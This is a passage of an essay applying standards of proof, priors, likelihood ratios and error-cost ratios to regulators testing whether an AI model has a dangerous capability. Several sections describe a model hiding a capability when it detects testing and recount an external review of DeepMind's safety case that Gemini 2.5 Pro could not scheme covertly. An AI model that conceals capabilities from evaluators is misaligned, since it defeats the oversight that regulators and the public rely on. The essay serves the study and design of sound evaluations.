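The prior can affect the number of trials as much as the standard does. Raising the prior probability that the capability is present from 50% to 90% adds about 219 trials, the same as raising the standard from a preponderance of the evidence to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Some of the smallest numbers in the table show a weakness of the method. A regulator who starts undecided needs only one failure to find absence more likely than not, because any evidence of absence raises its probability above 50%. One who starts 90% sure of absence can meet the clear and convincing standard without testing the model. Cohen's worry about thin evidence is reasonable here, and a regulator could address it by requiring a minimum number of trials whatever the prior.

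The regulator also has to decide what "present" means. It is safer to put the whole 50% probability of presence on the threshold success rate of 1%, because that is the hardest rate to rule out. If the regulator instead spread that probability evenly over all rates from 1% to 100%, two failures would be enough for clear and convincing evidence, since most of those rates are high. Yet two failures would barely help distinguish a 1% rate from zero.

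"Absent" also needs a definition. If it means a success rate of exactly zero, one genuine success disproves it. If it means a rate of 0.1%, the regulator, starting from even odds, needs 113 trials without a success instead of 101. The model can still pass after one success, but it would then need 368 trials in total, because a success multiplies the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.1% rate by ten.

### Who should set the prior?

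In Kaye's account, everyone applies the same standard of proof, but each decision-maker compares it with their own probability. After 200 failed trials, a developer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the capability is more than 98% sure that it doesn't, while a regulator who started at 90% is only 45% sure.

They can at least argue about evidence for their priors. Winkler and colleagues took the old contrast agent's known risk as the average for the new one, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. The resulting prior carried about as much weight as data on 28 patients. Winkler's team then varied that weight from one patient to 5,000. With data on 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction, the upper limit on the risk varied a good deal with the prior's weight but never went above 0.4%.

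Testers could start from an earlier model's success rate in the same way. But new models are usually more capable than the ones before them, so the average should be higher than the old rate.

A regulator could also set its prior by counting similar models. If 18 of the last 20 models trained with about as much computation had the capability, 90% would be a reasonable prior probability that the new model has it. The EU's presumption about large models is similar but doesn't assign a probability. The regulator should publish its prior before the test, so that developers can challenge it and nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

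Many lawyers dislike using priors, but Kaplow argues that avoiding them would do real harm in licensing, which controls what someone may do in future. If most applicants for a license would be dangerous, weak evidence should be enough to refuse an applicant. Doctors also use priors when they interpret a test, because a positive result for a rare disease is often wrong. Deciding whether a company may release a model is closer to licensing than to punishing someone for a past act.

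Testers can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors. For example, 299 straight failures divide the odds that the capability is present by about 20. A reader who began at 50% would then put the probability at 5%, and one who began at 90% would put it at 31%.

### A ceiling that more trials cannot raise

So far, the calculations assume that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of capable models in which the procedure would reveal the capability given enough trials. In the other capable models it always fails, perhaps because the testers' software has a bug. The likelihood ratio after n failures is then:

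(1 − d) + d × 0.99^n

More trials shrink the second term toward zero but leave 1 − d unchanged. If d is 80%, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2. So however many trials the model fails, a regulator who starts from even odds can be at most 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, sure that the capability is absent. One who starts out 90% sure that it is present can end up at most 36% sure that it is absent.

With an 80% detection rate and even prior odds, clear and convincing evidence takes 159 trials instead of 101, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt is impossible. A regulator who starts out 90% sure that the model has the capability needs a detection rate above 89% to find absence more likely than not, 96% for clear and convincing evidence, and 98.8% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

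Testers have to measure the detection rate on positive controls, and rates this high are difficult to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 89%, they would have to find the capability in all 26 of 26 independent controls. To show that it is at least 98.8%, they would have to find it in all 249 of 249.

Using different teams with different methods can raise the ceiling. In Kaur's example, a clean result from the skilled campaign divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine, so clean results from two independent campaigns of that kind would take a regulator from 90% sure that the model has the capability to 90% sure that it doesn't.

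This may not work on a model that can tell when people are testing it. Kaur argues that adding more kinds of tests has limited value if the model decides once to hide a capability and acts on that decision in every test. Such a model may also hide the capability better than the positive controls do, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

### Standards based on the cost of mistakes

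A regulator doesn't have to borrow its percentage from the courts. It could start from the harm that each mistake would do. Suppose a false clearance costs L times as much as a false alarm. Clearing the model then has the lower expected cost if:

probability of presence × L < probability of absence

This is true when the probability of absence is above L/(1 + L). The numbers of failures in the table assume even prior odds, a rate of either 1% or zero, and perfect detection. The last column gives the detection rate that the procedure must exceed to reach the standard at all.

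| L | Required probability of absence | Failures needed | Minimum detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 2.8 | 73.4% | 101 | 64% |
| 9.1 | 90.1% | 220 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | 459 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 688 | 99.9% |

Civil courts mostly use the standard in the top row. Hazel writes in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* that scholars generally assume the two kinds of error are equally bad in civil cases. A regulator who required clear and convincing evidence would in effect be treating a false clearance as only about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low if the capability is helping someone make a biological weapon and a false alarm means a few weeks' delay.

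The value of L has a modest effect on the number of trials, since making L ten times larger adds only about 229. A regulator unsure whether L is 100 or 1,000 could require 688 trials. Showing that the detection rate is high enough is harder than running more trials of the model. When L is 100, the procedure must reveal the capability in more than 99% of capable models, and testers would need 299 positive controls without a miss to show even 99%.

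Kaplow argues that a legal decision about future conduct should always take these costs into account. His rule is to prohibit an activity if:

likelihood ratio > (prior probability that it is harmless / prior probability that it is harmful) × (Loss / Gain)

*Loss* is the benefit that society gives up by prohibiting a harmless activity, and *Gain* is the net harm it avoids by prohibiting a harmful one. L is therefore Gain divided by Loss. In one of Kaplow's medical examples, the patient has a 20% chance of being ill and the test is uninformative, but treating a sick patient does 100 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The doctor should treat the patient, even though the patient is probably healthy. Similarly, a regulator might be right to refuse a license for a nuclear plant because of a small chance of disaster.

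No single percentage suits every decision, because the ratio of Gain to Loss can vary by orders of magnitude. Kaplow points out that a driving examiner should be much surer of an applicant who wants to carry hazardous cargo than of one who wants an ordinary license. For AI, the ratio also depends on the available safeguard. Suppose the odds start even and a false clearance would do 100 units of harm. If the safeguard is a filter that causes a loss of one unit when it isn't needed, the developer should have to show 459 failures to go without it. If the only safeguard is canceling the release, with a loss of 20 units, L is 5 and 161 failures are enough.

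High stakes alone don't justify a strict standard. If the harm from a harmful model and the benefit from a harmless one both grow tenfold, L stays the same. A complete calculation would also include how the standard affects what companies choose to develop, as Kaplow notes for drug approval.

The ratio between the two kinds of mistake that a rule produces depends on who comes before the court as well as on the standard of proof, so it should not be confused with L. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many people take this to mean that jurors should be at least 91% sure of guilt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) disputes that inference.

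The same is true of AI models. Suppose a regulator clears any model that fails 299 straight trials, and tests 1,000 models with success rates of either 1% or 0.1%. If 900 of them have the 1% rate, there will be about 45 false clearances and 26 false alarms. If only 100 do, there will be about 5 false clearances and 233 false alarms. The rule and the harm from each mistake are the same in both cases.

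*Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* (Kobayashi, Gelbach and Burtis, 2017) makes a related criticism of the fixed 5% significance level. It treats significance levels and standards of proof as two often conflicting ways of balancing the costs of error, and proposes replacing the fixed level with likelihood-ratio tests. The 299-trial rule illustrates the problem with a fixed level. Since 299 failures divide the odds that the capability is present by about 20, the rule is right for a regulator with even prior odds only if L is about 20. If the regulator starts with a 90% probability that the capability is present, the rule is right only if L is about 2, and if the regulator starts with 10%, only if L is about 180. A regulator who always requires 299 trials therefore gives the same mistake very different weights in different cases.

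### When an acceptable model sometimes succeeds

Kaur also uses the cost ratio but makes a harder comparison, between a dangerous rate and a rate half as high. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the evidence has to reduce the odds of the dangerous rate by a factor of 100.

| Dangerous rate | Clean trials to favor half that rate | Clean trials to favor a rate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 459 |
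| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 46,050 |

Kaur considers the 915 trials easily feasible under current practice and the 92,097 not feasible. For dangers too rare for any practical test, Kaur recommends that regulators require other kinds of evidence instead of bigger tests.

Requiring 915 trials without a success may be too strict, because it would nearly always reject an acceptable model. A model with a 0.5% success rate has only a 1% chance of failing all 915. The regulator could instead let the developer continue testing after a success. Each success doubles the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 138 further failures cancel it out. A model with a 0.5% rate would then need about 3,000 trials on average to pass.

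Kaur also compares the weight of a clean result with that of a single harmful output. The table shows how each result, in a test of 520 prompts, changes the odds that the model's true rate is the dangerous rate rather than half that rate.

| Dangerous rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 14 | divided by 7 |
| 0.5% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
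| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |

A clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence because a dangerous model would probably have produced several harmful outputs. Below it, almost any model would produce a clean result, so one harmful output is more informative. Larger tests make clean results useful at lower rates. With 100,000 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence at about 0.0007%.

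This comparison is about how often a model does something harmful. If the question is whether the model can do it at all, one reproduced success is much stronger evidence than no successes in the number of trials required for any of these rates.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% probability that a capability is absent. If the law requires the developer to prove absence by clear and convincing evidence, the model is blocked, because 60% is less than 73.4%. If the law instead requires a regulator to prove presence by a preponderance of the evidence, the same test result allows the model through, because the probability of presence is only 40%.

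The next table shows how many consecutive failures the developer needs to prove its case if the decision-maker starts out 90% sure that the model has the capability. It again compares a success rate of 1% with a rate of zero, so a single success counts against the developer.

| Who must prove what | Failures needed | Chance of clearing a 1% model | Chance of blocking a 0.1% model |
|---|---|---|---|
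| Regulator: presence, clear and convincing | 118 | 31% | 11% |
| Regulator: presence, preponderance | 219 | 11% | 20% |
| Developer: absence, preponderance | 219 | 11% | 20% |
| Developer: absence, clear and convincing | 320 | 4% | 27% |
| Developer: absence, beyond a reasonable doubt | 439 | 1% | 36% |

Under the preponderance standard, the burden of proof decides the case only if the probability is exactly 50%, so the number of trials is the same whoever bears it. Under the clear and convincing evidence standard, moving the burden from the regulator to the developer adds 202 trials.

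Moving the burden of proof makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. *Statistical Error and Legal Error* (1988) makes a similar point about *Hepps*, a Supreme Court case on who must prove whether a published statement is true. Courts can wrongly accept a false statement or wrongly reject a true one whichever side has the burden.

The burden of proof also affects who pays for testing. If the decision-maker starts undecided and nobody runs a test, the side with the burden loses. A developer with the burden therefore has a reason to test thoroughly, and it has better access to the model than anyone else. But it also has a reason to test in ways unlikely to reveal the capability, so the regulator needs to check the detection rate even when the developer has the burden.

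### A fixed number or a judgment?

With a fixed rule, developers would know before a test how many trials they need and what result would clear the model. Two companies with the same results would get the same answer, and an auditor could check it. Officials would also find it harder to relax the standard for a popular product just before its launch. A phrase such as "clear and convincing" offers less protection because judges disagree widely about what it means.

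The objections to a numerical standard of proof are partly practical. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* rejects both Kaplow's rule and Edward Cheng's probability ratios as unworkable in court. It argues that comparing the two sides' explanations is closer to how people naturally reason and avoids the paradoxes that probabilities create.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also decided against publishing likelihood ratios. They had spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They considered scoring the evidence numerically, but the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped, so they used verbal grades instead. For instance, they judged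 that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use.

The reviewers mainly objected to assumptions that no number of trials could test. DeepMind had argued that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers replied that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm", which a regulator would need to do before estimating L. The reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident.

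These are good reasons not to reduce a whole safety argument to one number, but they apply more to some parts of it than to others. A regulator can set the threshold rate, the prior, L and the minimum number of trials before testing starts. It can then ask a panel of experts to judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger and how likely the procedure was to reveal the capability. A developer could easily game a rule based only on the number of trials by running 459 of them with a careless prompt.

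The panel can also use arithmetic to see which disagreements matter. Suppose its members can't agree whether the detection rate is 80% or 95%. Starting from even odds, the probability of absence can reach at most 83% or 95%, respectively. Either figure could satisfy the clear and convincing standard, so the panel could leave the question open. If the standard were proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the panel would have to settle the question or ask for more positive controls.
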